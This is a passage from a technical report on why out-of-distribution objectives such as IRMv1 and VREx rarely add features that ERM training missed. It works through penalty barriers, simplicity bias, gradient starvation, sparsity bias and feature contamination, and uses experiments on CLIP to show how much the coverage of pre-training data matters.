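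$$\frac{d\mathbf{c}}{dt}=-2\lambda\,\mathbf{H}\,\mathbf{c}+(\text{a small effect of the ordinary loss})$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ is a matrix that depends on the inputs and the filters. Chen and colleagues show that $\mathbf{H}$ barely changes while the filters are small. The penalty then decays exponentially, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it decay faster. It is gone before the filters have had time to turn toward either feature.

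The required $\lambda$ depends on the size of the starting weights. The theorem's formula gives about 35 for the values in Chen and colleagues' simulation, but they used 100 million. In that simulation, neither feature grew without pre-training. After ERM pre-training, IRMv1 increased the shape weight and reduced the color weight.

### The barrier in a one-feature example

A calculation made for this report shows why the starting point matters so much. Suppose there is only one feature, which agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the network outputs $a$ times that feature. The output is a logit, meaning that $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the probability the network gives to the label that the feature indicates. The IRMv1 penalty in each environment is then

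$$\lambda\,\big[a\,(\sigma(a)-0.75)\big]^2$$

The second factor is the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, and it is zero at $a=\ln 3\approx1.10$, the best possible weight. The first factor is zero when the network outputs nothing. The penalty therefore vanishes at both points and rises between them, to a peak of about $0.0041\lambda$. For $\lambda=10{,}000$, which is in the middle of the range that Zhang and colleagues searched for IRMv1, the numbers are:

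| Weight $a$ | Ordinary loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.60 | 41 |
| 1.10 | 0.56 | 0 |

Learning the feature would lower the loss by 0.13, but gradient descent with small steps can't cross the barrier of 41 that stands in the way. At a starting weight of 0.01, the penalty's slope is already about 50 times that of the loss and pushes the weight back toward zero. The weight settles near $2/\lambda$, or 0.0002, where the network is 50.005% confident in its answers. If ERM pre-training has already brought the weight to 1.10, the penalty is zero and IRMv1 leaves the weight unchanged.

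The barrier traps the weight only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 16. Below that, the ordinary loss moves the weight all the way to 1.10, which is presumably why it helps to keep the penalty low at first. For example, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) reports a synthetic experiment that phased in the IRM loss over the first 4,000 epochs, with a final $\lambda$ of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues consider such schedules comparable to ERM pre-training. Theorem 4.2 therefore applies to a way of using IRMv1 that most practitioners already avoid.

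In the theory of Wang and colleagues, IRMv1 doesn't hold a feature's weight at exactly zero, as some penalties do once they are strong enough. When the weight is a product of two parameters, as in a two-layer network, the IRMv1 penalty near zero grows with the fourth power of those parameters, while the ordinary loss changes with their square. The loss therefore has the larger effect at first, and the feature begins to grow, but it then stalls at a tiny value, as in the one-feature example.

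### Other objectives have no such barrier

Zhang and colleagues mapped the penalties of IRMv1, VREx and spectral decoupling for a two-bit version of ColoredMNIST. All three penalties are low when the network's outputs are close to zero, and the researchers suggest this is why training from random initialization does so badly. For IRMv1, the low penalty near zero agrees with the calculation above.

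VREx differs in that its penalty is zero for any network that uses only shape, whatever weight it puts on shape. The penalty therefore stays at zero along the whole path from no output to the right solution. In the two-feature model, training with VREx in small steps from zero should learn shape and almost ignore color. But in the experiment VREx scored 53.1% from a random start, barely different from IRMv1, so something else must be limiting it. One possible cause is the shape of the loss surface, where Zhang and colleagues found long, narrow ravines that gradient descent has trouble following.

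GroupDRO has no penalty. As Zhang and colleagues point out, its gradient is an average of the gradients from the separate environments, with non-negative weights. It should therefore be able to learn features from scratch, much as ERM does. Chen and colleagues' proof can't explain why its features turned out no better than ERM's. One possible reason is that the two objectives learn in similar ways.

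### After pre-training

Chen and colleagues prove two further results about the first IRMv1 step after ERM pre-training, but only for a linear activation and the ColoredMNIST rates.

By Proposition 4.3, once ERM has converged, the next IRMv1 step increases the network's shape weight and reduces its color weight. The gradient of the ordinary loss is then zero, so only the penalty changes the weights. Like the color predictor in the two-bit example, the network is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other. Relying less on color and more on shape reduces both errors. According to Chen and colleagues, this explains why OOD performance depends on ERM pre-training and why more pre-training helps.

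Under Corollary 4.4, if a network has learned color but not shape, the next IRMv1 step makes the shape weight even smaller. This is the closest the theory comes to showing that OOD objectives can't add a missing feature, but it relies on assumptions that are stronger than they look.

The corollary specifies only that the color weight is of ordinary size, but a check made for this report suggests that the exact size matters. With a shape weight of zero and the ColoredMNIST rates, the penalty pushes shape down when the color weight is below about 1.56 and up when it is above. If ERM trained on color alone until it converged, the color weight would be 1.73, and the first IRMv1 step from there would strengthen shape, contrary to the corollary.

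The reason is the network's level of confidence. Adding a little shape makes its answers more accurate, which justifies more confidence. If the color weight is small, the network is already underconfident in both environments, and adding shape makes that worse. If the color weight is 1.73, the network is overconfident in the environment where color is less reliable. Adding shape reduces that overconfidence, which outweighs the harm in the other environment. The corollary does hold for smaller color weights if $\lambda$ is large enough for the penalty to overcome the ordinary loss, which always favors adding shape. At a color weight of 1, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 8.

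It's also unclear where such a network would come from. With the ColoredMNIST rates, shape under ERM starts out growing five-sevenths as fast as color and ends at 1.10, compared with 1.73 for color, so it is never close to zero when color is strong. Chen and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as an invariant feature much weaker than the spurious one, a limited number of training steps, and neural networks' preference for simple features, though their model doesn't cover the last.

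### Why a perfect start drifts

The same two-feature model helps explain why networks drift away from a perfect start. A network with a weight of 1.10 on shape and none on color has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, and because the penalty is a square, its slope there is also zero. But the ordinary loss still falls if color gets some weight, since color helps in both training environments. The first step is therefore always toward color, however large $\lambda$ is, and the penalty starts to counteract this only after the network has moved.

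In a model with just two weights, the resistance soon stops the drift. By this report's calculation, the color weight settles at about 0.02 when $\lambda$ is 10,000, which is far too small to matter. The two-weight model therefore explains the direction of the drift but not its size. A real network can change in many more ways, and several researchers have found solutions that satisfy an invariance penalty without being invariant.

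In Kamath and colleagues' example, the linear form of IRM did worse than ERM for this reason. Training on more environments doesn't necessarily help. In one of their settings, it can help only if color contradicts the label between 29% and 71% of the time, averaged over the environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, a predictor that uses only non-invariant features can satisfy the IRM constraint with a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. Minimizing the training loss under that constraint would then favor the non-invariant predictor. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) adds that if the training environments are very similar and a spurious feature gives a low enough training loss, the IRMv1 penalty can stay small in training and become large in the test environment.

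The penalty is also close to zero when a network has memorized its training images and classifies them all correctly with high confidence, whichever features it uses. As confidence rises, the slope of the loss shrinks faster than the output grows, so each term of $C_e$ approaches zero.

### How far the proof reaches

With a linear activation, the network in Theorem 4.1 is a linear model with its weights written in a more complicated way, as Chen and colleagues note. Both features are already separate directions in the input, so creating a feature is the same as giving it a larger weight. The proofs for linear activations don't describe the harder task of a deep network that has to turn pixels into a detector for horns.

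Chen and colleagues sketch an extension of Theorem 4.1 to non-linear activations. It relies on an earlier result that wide two-layer networks behave almost like linear models early in training, so it doesn't cover features that appear only later, when the network no longer behaves that way.

The theorems also cover only limited forms of training. In Theorem 4.1, the largest allowed step size shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the theorem doesn't cover the large learning rates that Barsbey and colleagues found helpful. In Theorem 4.2, the bound on how much the features can grow loosens as training continues. The theorem covers the period in which the penalty collapses but doesn't by itself rule out learning afterwards, although the weight does stay trapped in the one-feature example. Proposition 4.3 and Corollary 4.4 cover only a single step, and a weight that falls in the first step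 may rise later.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they study only how strongly each feature correlates with the label. They leave out how difficult a feature is to learn and how many features a network has room for.

Experiments on text are consistent with the view that a penalty weakens what ERM would have learned. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested IRM on a text-classification task in which actors' names serve as a shortcut. Every penalty strength reduced reliance on the names. In the setting with the fewest inserted names, a penalty weight of 10 lowered a measure of this reliance from 0.160 to 0.124. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 74.1%, which is about as much as it varied between runs. Stronger penalties reduced reliance further but made the classifier less accurate.

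### Results that don't fit a strict reading

Zhang and colleagues found that too much ERM pre-training could lower test accuracy by more than 20 points, and that the best amount differed between methods. They attribute this to the loss surface, where the loss often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one, and call the effect of additional pre-training essentially unpredictable. If OOD objectives only reweighted what ERM has learned, and ERM kept learning, longer pre-training should never hurt.

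Overfitting may contribute. Chen and colleagues stopped ERM early on ColoredMNIST to prevent it. They also report, based on images of what the networks respond to, that ERM concentrates more on spurious features as training goes on and even forgets some features it had learned. The number of ERM epochs is therefore a poor measure of how many useful features a network has. Theorem 4.1 doesn't capture this forgetting, because both weights in it only grow until they converge.

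The other difficulty comes from freezing the feature extractor. Training only the last layer already allows any reweighting of the final features, so if reweighting were all that OOD objectives did, freezing the layers below would cost nothing. Chen and colleagues ran the objectives both ways after ERM pre-training on ColoredMNIST:

| | ERM features frozen | ERM features free to change |
|---|---|---|
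| IRMv1 | 59.8% | 67.3% |
| VREx | 66.0% | 68.6% |
| Fishr | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| CLOvE | 65.8% | 58.7% |
| IGA | 62.4% | 51.2% |

IRMv1 did 7.5 points better when it could change the features, so it must have improved the feature extractor. It may have strengthened a shape feature that ERM had learned only weakly, as Proposition 4.3 describes, or separated shape from color in neurons that responded to both, so the gain doesn't prove that it created a feature from scratch. CLOvE and IGA did worse when they could change the features, as happened in the experiments with a perfect start. On a variant of the task where shape is the better predictor in training, IRMv1 again did better with unfrozen features, at 76.9% against 73.8%, but the gap is within the variation between runs.

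On more realistic data, it's hard to see any effect of freezing. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals used for tumor detection. When they chose settings using data from the training hospitals, IRMv1 scored 68.6% with trainable features and 69.6% with frozen ones. Repeated runs differed by 7 to 10 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

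Missing features also can't fully explain why OOD objectives disappoint on such data. Chen and colleagues applied GroupDRO, IRMv1, VREx and a combination of the last two to ERM-trained networks on six real datasets. On CivilComments, all four raised worst-group accuracy from 55.5% to about 69%. On the other five datasets, the changes were small or within the variation between runs. On FMoW, a collection of satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 33.6% with ERM and between 33.0% and 33.5% with the four objectives. But accuracy there rose to 42.0% when the researchers refitted the last layer of the ERM network using additional data from outside the training distribution. The ERM features could therefore support a better classifier than the ones the OOD objectives produced.

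*The Objective Decides* (2026) found a similar gap between having a feature and using it, this time in twelve models that predict how a physical system will change. A probe could perfectly recover a conserved quantity (one that stays the same as the system changes) from all twelve. But their accuracy outside the training distribution ranged from 14% to 100%, and it correlated closely with how much each model used the quantity in its predictions. The training objective can therefore greatly affect this accuracy even when it adds no feature that a probe can detect.

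## Why does ordinary training leave useful features out?

If OOD objectives rarely add features, whatever ERM leaves out is likely to stay out. In Chen and colleagues' two-feature model, ERM learns shape at full strength alongside color, so it leaves nothing out. Real networks don't always learn every feature this well. When Kirichenko and colleagues made color match the class in nearly every training image, the network performed much worse, even after they refit its last layer, than one that had never been able to rely on color. This happens partly because of which features a network learns first, and partly because of what happens to the others afterwards.

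### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four pieces.

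They built datasets with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling all the banded features made no difference to the predictions, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. This was true even with 249 banded features.

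The same thing happened with real images. Each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard types of network relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features would give higher accuracy. In another dataset, a network using only the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the seven-band features could reach 100%. The trained networks scored 94% to 95%, and a search over learning rates and other settings didn't help. When the simple feature was removed, the same kinds of network reached 100% with the same number of examples, so they had enough data and capacity to learn the seven-band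 features.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs are a simple feature, a three-band feature and many that are pure noise. After a short period of training, the weights on the simple feature are far larger than those on the three-band feature, which have barely moved from their random starting values. A rough explanation is that the three-band feature has the same average in both classes, because one class occupies the middle band and the other occupies both outer bands. A small weight on this feature helps at one outer band and hurts at the other, so the gradient nearly cancels. The simple feature has a different average in each class, so its weights get a clear gradient from the first step.

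The shuffling experiments show what a network's output depends on, so they can't distinguish an unused feature from a missing one. Refitting the last layer is more informative. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) reports gaps between refitted and directly trained networks for stacked images in which the digit had matched the label 99% of the time. The gap was 3 points when the other half of the image showed clothes and 9 when it showed photographs of objects. It was larger for the harder feature, as expected from simplicity bias.

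It is unclear how extreme the bias is in ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the features in those datasets are easier to identify.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains which feature comes first, but not why the others fail to follow. One reason is the logistic loss, which most classifiers use in some form:

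$$\ell=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad m=y\,f(x)$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the prediction is right, and grows with the network's confidence. Each example changes the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.018 at a margin of 4, and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. The network therefore learns very little about a second feature from an example it already classifies confidently using the first. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

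Suppose two features always agree with the label, and one is three times as large as the other. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes 1,000 steps of size 0.1. If it trained on only the smaller feature, that feature would end up contributing about 4.6 to the margin. When it trains on both, the larger feature contributes 6.2 and the smaller one 0.7.

Starvation is less severe if the easy feature makes mistakes. Suppose that color matches the label in a fraction $p$ of the images, that shape makes its errors independently of color, and that the network has already given color its best weight. The gradient for learning shape is then $4p(1-p)$ times what it would be without color:

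| Color matches label | Gradient left for shape |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99.5% | 2% |
| 100% | approaches 0 |

The figure for the ColoredMNIST training images is 51%, which helps explain why ERM learns shape so well in Chen and colleagues' model. The table is also consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that refitting falls well short only when the color match exceeds 95%. Their task had five classes, though, so the exact figures aren't directly comparable.

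In this simple model, shape eventually gets its full weight whenever $p$ is below 100%. Starvation only delays this, but training may stop before it happens. A large network can also memorize the few images where color is wrong, and those images then stop providing a gradient too.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

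$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

that is, if making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature $j$. They prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength that are slightly coupled, meaning that individual training examples involve both. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network whose output is almost a linear function of its weights. In such a network the available features are essentially fixed at the start, so the theorem is about how strongly the network uses a feature and not whether a deep network would build it.

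A small change in the training data can make a network leave out a useful feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer network on points in a plane whose two classes a straight line couldn't quite separate, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer didn't restore the curved boundary.

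Their remedy is spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs to keep the network from becoming too confident in one feature. A network trained this way scored 68.4% in ColoredMNIST's test environment, against 23.7% for ERM. It wasn't told which environment each image came from, but they did use test data to choose the settings. When they removed the digits and left only the reversed colors, this network was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ERM network. So it had learned color too, but was much less confident in it, which allowed shape to outweigh color. However, the method isn't dependable, since it was among those that failed with randomly initialized networks in Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou's experiments.

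Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature works equally well on the test data, ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting to them.

### Features that training discards

Starvation keeps a network from learning a feature, but training can also remove one it has already learned. Yang and colleagues call the tendency to end up with few features sparsity bias. They attribute it to stochastic gradient descent (which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples), weight decay (a penalty on the squares of the weights) and stopping training early. In a simplified account by Zhang and Bottou, training explores features more or less at random, and those that reduce the training loss are more likely to remain. A feature that repeats what the others provide doesn't reduce the loss, so it may disappear.

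The effect of weight decay depends on which layers it penalizes. Suppose features A and B carry the same information, but B is 10% weaker. If the penalty applies only to the last layer, the network minimizes it by using both features, with a weight of about 0.55 on A and 0.50 on B to produce an output of 1. In a two-layer network, a feature's effect is the product of a weight into a hidden unit and a weight out of it. If the penalty applies to both weights, the smallest penalty for an overall effect of $w$ is proportional to $|w|$ instead of $w^2$. The network then minimizes the penalty by putting everything on A and nothing on B, so it loses B.

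Losing B does no harm on the training distribution, and a theorem by Zhang and Bottou makes this precise. Suppose two training runs both find representations for which $C_P^*$, the cost of the best linear classifier on the training distribution $P$, is as low as it can possibly be. Then

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)\ \le\ C_P^*(\Phi_1)=C_P^*(\Phi_2)\ \le\ C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)$$

The first step holds because adding features can't raise the loss, and the last holds because no representation can have a lower loss than the optimal one. All the losses must therefore be equal, so joining the two representations doesn't lower the loss on $P$.

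This argument fails on a new distribution $Q$. If one network recognizes cows by their horns and another by their hooves, both may be perfect on photographs of whole animals, but only the first works on photographs of heads. The training loss is the same for both networks, and using both features would not lower it. The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and no limit on the number of features. It shows only that two optimal networks may differ on $Q$, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

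Zhang and Bottou tested the effect of weight decay by training a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on one dataset and fitting a linear probe to its features on another. The two datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| | No weight decay | Slight weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 features, probed on CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 29.2% |
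| Trained and tested on CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 features, probed on CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 75.9% |

For both datasets, weight decay improved accuracy on the original task but made the features less useful for the other task. Accuracy on the other task fell by about 20 points with features learned on CIFAR-10, but by only 3 with features learned on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that telling a hundred classes apart takes more features, so fewer are redundant. A developer who chose the amount of weight decay by accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have picked the network that transferred far worse. The probes used only the last layer, so some of the lost information may still have been present in earlier layers.

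Another of their experiments suggests that networks learn useful features and later lose them. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of 100 bird species for 1,000 epochs with a high learning rate, saving a copy every 200 epochs. Each test used five species absent from the training data, with one labeled photograph of each. A linear classifier was right 59.7% of the time using features from the best single copy, and 72.6% using features from all five. On miniImageNet, which contains more varied objects, the scores were 52.8% and 61.9%.

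If the final copy had kept everything useful from the earlier ones, joining them should have added little. The joined representation is five times as large, but size can't fully explain the gain, because Zhang and Bottou trained one network of the original size to reproduce the outputs of all five copies, and it still reached 68.4% on the birds. The gain could still come from averaging out noise in features that all the copies share. A more direct test would be to find a particular feature in an early copy and look for it in the last one.

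### A mixture that needs two features

Yang and colleagues constructed an example in which a network loses a feature even though its training data include the later task and are unlimited. The network can compute two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. There are four distributions, each with three possible inputs, given here as $(\varphi_1,\varphi_2)$:

| | Inputs with label +1 | Inputs with label −1 |
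|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | (1, 0), half the time | (0, 1) and (0, −1), a quarter each |
| $P_2$ | (−1, 0), half the time | (0, 1) and (0, −1), a quarter each |
| $P_3$ | (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a quarter each | (0, 1), half the time |
| $P_4$ | (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a quarter each | (0, −1), half the time |

A classifier needs only one feature on each distribution: $\varphi_1$ on $P_1$ and $P_2$, and $\varphi_2$ on $P_3$ and $P_4$. In $P_1$, for instance, the label is +1 exactly when $\varphi_1$ is greater than 0.5.

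Suppose we now train on a mixture that is 40% $P_1$ and 20% each of the others. The two positive points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), make up 30% and 20% of the data, and the two negative points 25% each. No straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point, (−1, 0), and gets the other 80% of the data right. The rule for $P_1$ already reaches this accuracy using $\varphi_1$ alone, so a network with a sparsity bias keeps $\varphi_1$ and drops $\varphi_2$.

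Refitting the last layer afterwards solves $P_1$ and $P_2$. But on $P_3$ and $P_4$, the best threshold on $\varphi_1$ is right only 75% of the time, while a network trained directly on either one would make no mistakes. With a different mixture, the network might keep $\varphi_2$ instead and fail on $P_1$ and $P_2$. More data from the same mixture wouldn't help, because the network already has the best classifier for it.

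This result depends on several assumptions. The network must make some errors on the mixture, since a model with no errors on the mixture would have none on any of its parts. Later training must either refit only the last layer or change the weights so little that it amounts to a linear refit. The network must be unable to combine its two features non-linearly. If it could compute the absolute value of $\varphi_1$, that value would be 1 for every positive point and 0 for every negative point, and would solve all four tasks.

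The sparsity bias is also an assumption, and the example often depends on it. Yang and colleagues judge the classifier by how many mistakes it makes. Under the logistic loss, the best linear classifier for the 40-20-20-20 mixture ignores $\varphi_2$ only because $P_3$ and $P_4$ have equal shares. If one were more common than the other, the best classifier would give $\varphi_2$ some weight. The example therefore shows that a network can lose a needed feature under the right conditions, but not how often this happens.

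### Feature contamination

In all these explanations, OOD performance is poor because the network lacks features. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue from theory in *Feature Contamination* that a network can also fail because it learns background features unrelated to the label and mixes them with the useful ones.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues began with an experiment on CLIP and other large pre-trained models. For each model, they trained a randomly initialized network with the same architecture to reproduce the original's representation of the training images. They then fitted linear probes to both. The copies did about as well as the originals on the training distribution, but much worse on other distributions. On several variants of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the pre-trained ones. CLIP had seen a far wider range of images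 than its copy, which could partly explain the difference. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reject this explanation, citing evidence that CLIP stays robust when its training data exclude images like those in the tests. But the CLIP results in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* suggest that its robustness does depend on having seen such images.

The theory concerns a two-layer network with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and an example can change the unit's weights only if the unit is active on it. During training, many units become active almost only on one class. Suppose a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes. In a linear network, examples from the first class push a unit's weight on this feature up, and examples from the second class cancel this by pushing it down by the same amount. A ReLU unit that is inactive on the second class gets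 only the upward push, so it learns the background feature even though the feature doesn't help predict the class.

The harm appears when the background changes. Take a unit with a weight of 1 on a useful feature and a weight of 1 on a background feature. If both features are 0.5 in training, the unit's input is 1. If the background feature is −0.5 at test time, the input falls to 0 and the unit stops responding, even though the useful feature hasn't changed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that, in their model, the training loss approaches zero while the loss under such a shift stays high. Slight weight decay doesn't prevent this. They also prove that linear networks don't have the problem, so theories based on linear models, including Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, can't capture it.

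The proof assumes two classes, a fixed last layer, and background features that are independent of the label and of one another. The evidence from deep networks is less direct. When the researchers added a border of red pixels to CIFAR-10 images, with colors unrelated to the labels, a ResNet's learned features visibly changed color. The mixed neurons that Le and colleagues found in skin-lesion networks might be a related case, although the patches in their data did predict the label. Joining more features of this kind wouldn't necessarily help, because the useful part would still be mixed with background features. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that diverse pre-training keeps background features but puts them into a form that a linear classifier can separate from the useful ones.

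### When fewer features are better

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that sparsity helps a network generalize. They imagine a network that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in images whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "cat" and the rule "cat if the pixel is red, dog if it is yellow" fit the training data equally well, but give opposite answers whenever that pixel is yellow. The first rule depends on fewer features, so a preference for sparse rules avoids the second rule's errors on those images.

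Their main theorem assumes that the true rule depends on at most $k$ of $n$ features, and that the learner considers only rules that do the same. With at least

$$C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every such rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on any test distribution that leaves the joint distribution of certain features unchanged. These are the features used by the learned rule or by the true rule, at most $2k$ in total. All the others may change arbitrarily. Here $C$ is a constant and $d$ measures how flexible the rules are. Since $n$ appears only inside a logarithm, going from a thousand candidate features to a million merely doubles that term.

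The guarantee doesn't cover a sparse rule that relies on the wrong feature. In a version of ColoredMNIST where color always matched the digit class in training, a rule that used only color would classify every training example correctly. The test environment changes how color and shape occur together, so the theorem's condition fails. The theorem also takes the features as given, so it doesn't address whether a network will learn them. An extension covers rules that depend on a few combinations of the inputs, which is closer to what the first layer of a network computes.

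Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the result with census data. They trained classifiers in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested them in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 input columns each classifier used:

| Columns used | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

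With 8 columns, the classifier lacked useful information in both states. Beyond about 100, extra columns made almost no difference in California but eventually lowered performance by more than 9 points in Texas. The researchers describe this as an association because they couldn't check the theorem's condition on real data.

These results are compatible with Zhang and Bottou's, because a classifier can be sparse, using only a few features, even when the representation beneath it is rich. Using few features helps when their relation to the label is stable, especially if there is little data from the new distribution to determine which other features are reliable. Discarding features from the representation is riskier, because a later classifier can ignore features it doesn't need but can't recover missing ones. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining benefits from both a rich representation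 and a sparse classifier, since it starts with many features and gives the unhelpful ones zero weight.

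## How much does the coverage of pre-training data decide?

Most of the networks described so far were trained on a few thousand to about a million images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images and their captions. A model trained on that much data might already have the features it needs for most ordinary tasks, and the coverage of its pre-training data would then matter more than any later training objective. Experiments on CLIP largely support this. But a model can be trained on the right kind of image without learning the features it needs, and good coverage doesn't protect it from a biased fine-tuning set.

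CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes an image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the task.

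### What makes CLIP robust?

Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, captions in training, phrases at test time, and the contrastive loss (the rule that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart).

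A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on shifted images too, so they needed a measure that separates the two. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts an ordinary ImageNet model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is whatever it achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

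Earlier researchers had ruled out dataset size as an explanation for robustness, since training on a random part of the same data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some models on this text and others on the class labels of the same images. Both kinds of model were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP.

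The researchers also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without its language training, using 15 million Flickr images. They trained a network first on the images alone, then on rough labels made by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, while a CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Like the language training, the text prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss made little difference to robustness.

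That leaves the training distribution, whose diversity Fang and colleagues credit. But they compared whole datasets that differ in many ways, so their experiments don't isolate diversity. Size can still matter for accuracy itself. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Models on Out-of-distribution Generalization* found that model size and pre-training set size must increase together to improve OOD accuracy.

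### Similar images and similar styles

CLIP may do well on unusual test images because it has seen nearly the same images before. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this for LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that have one in ImageNet's own training set.

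A version of the collection with 200 million images included 8.3 million that were closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was. When CLIP was retrained without them, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would get only about 14%, so close matches explain just a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The pruned collection still contained plenty of drawings, though. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by several of the same researchers, estimates that even the most heavily pruned version had at least 11 million "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and cartoons. This time the researchers trained a classifier to recognize the style of an image and used it to assemble a training set of photographs only. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The results were:

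| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for it. The model did learn something about renditions from photographs, however, since the more photographs it had seen, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy.

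The two studies fit together if CLIP can recognize a sketch of a dog after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training CLIP models on carefully controlled mixtures. They started with a set of photographs that covered all the classes, added various other images, and kept the total size of the training set about the same. These are the accuracies on sketches from a fixed group of classes:

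| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

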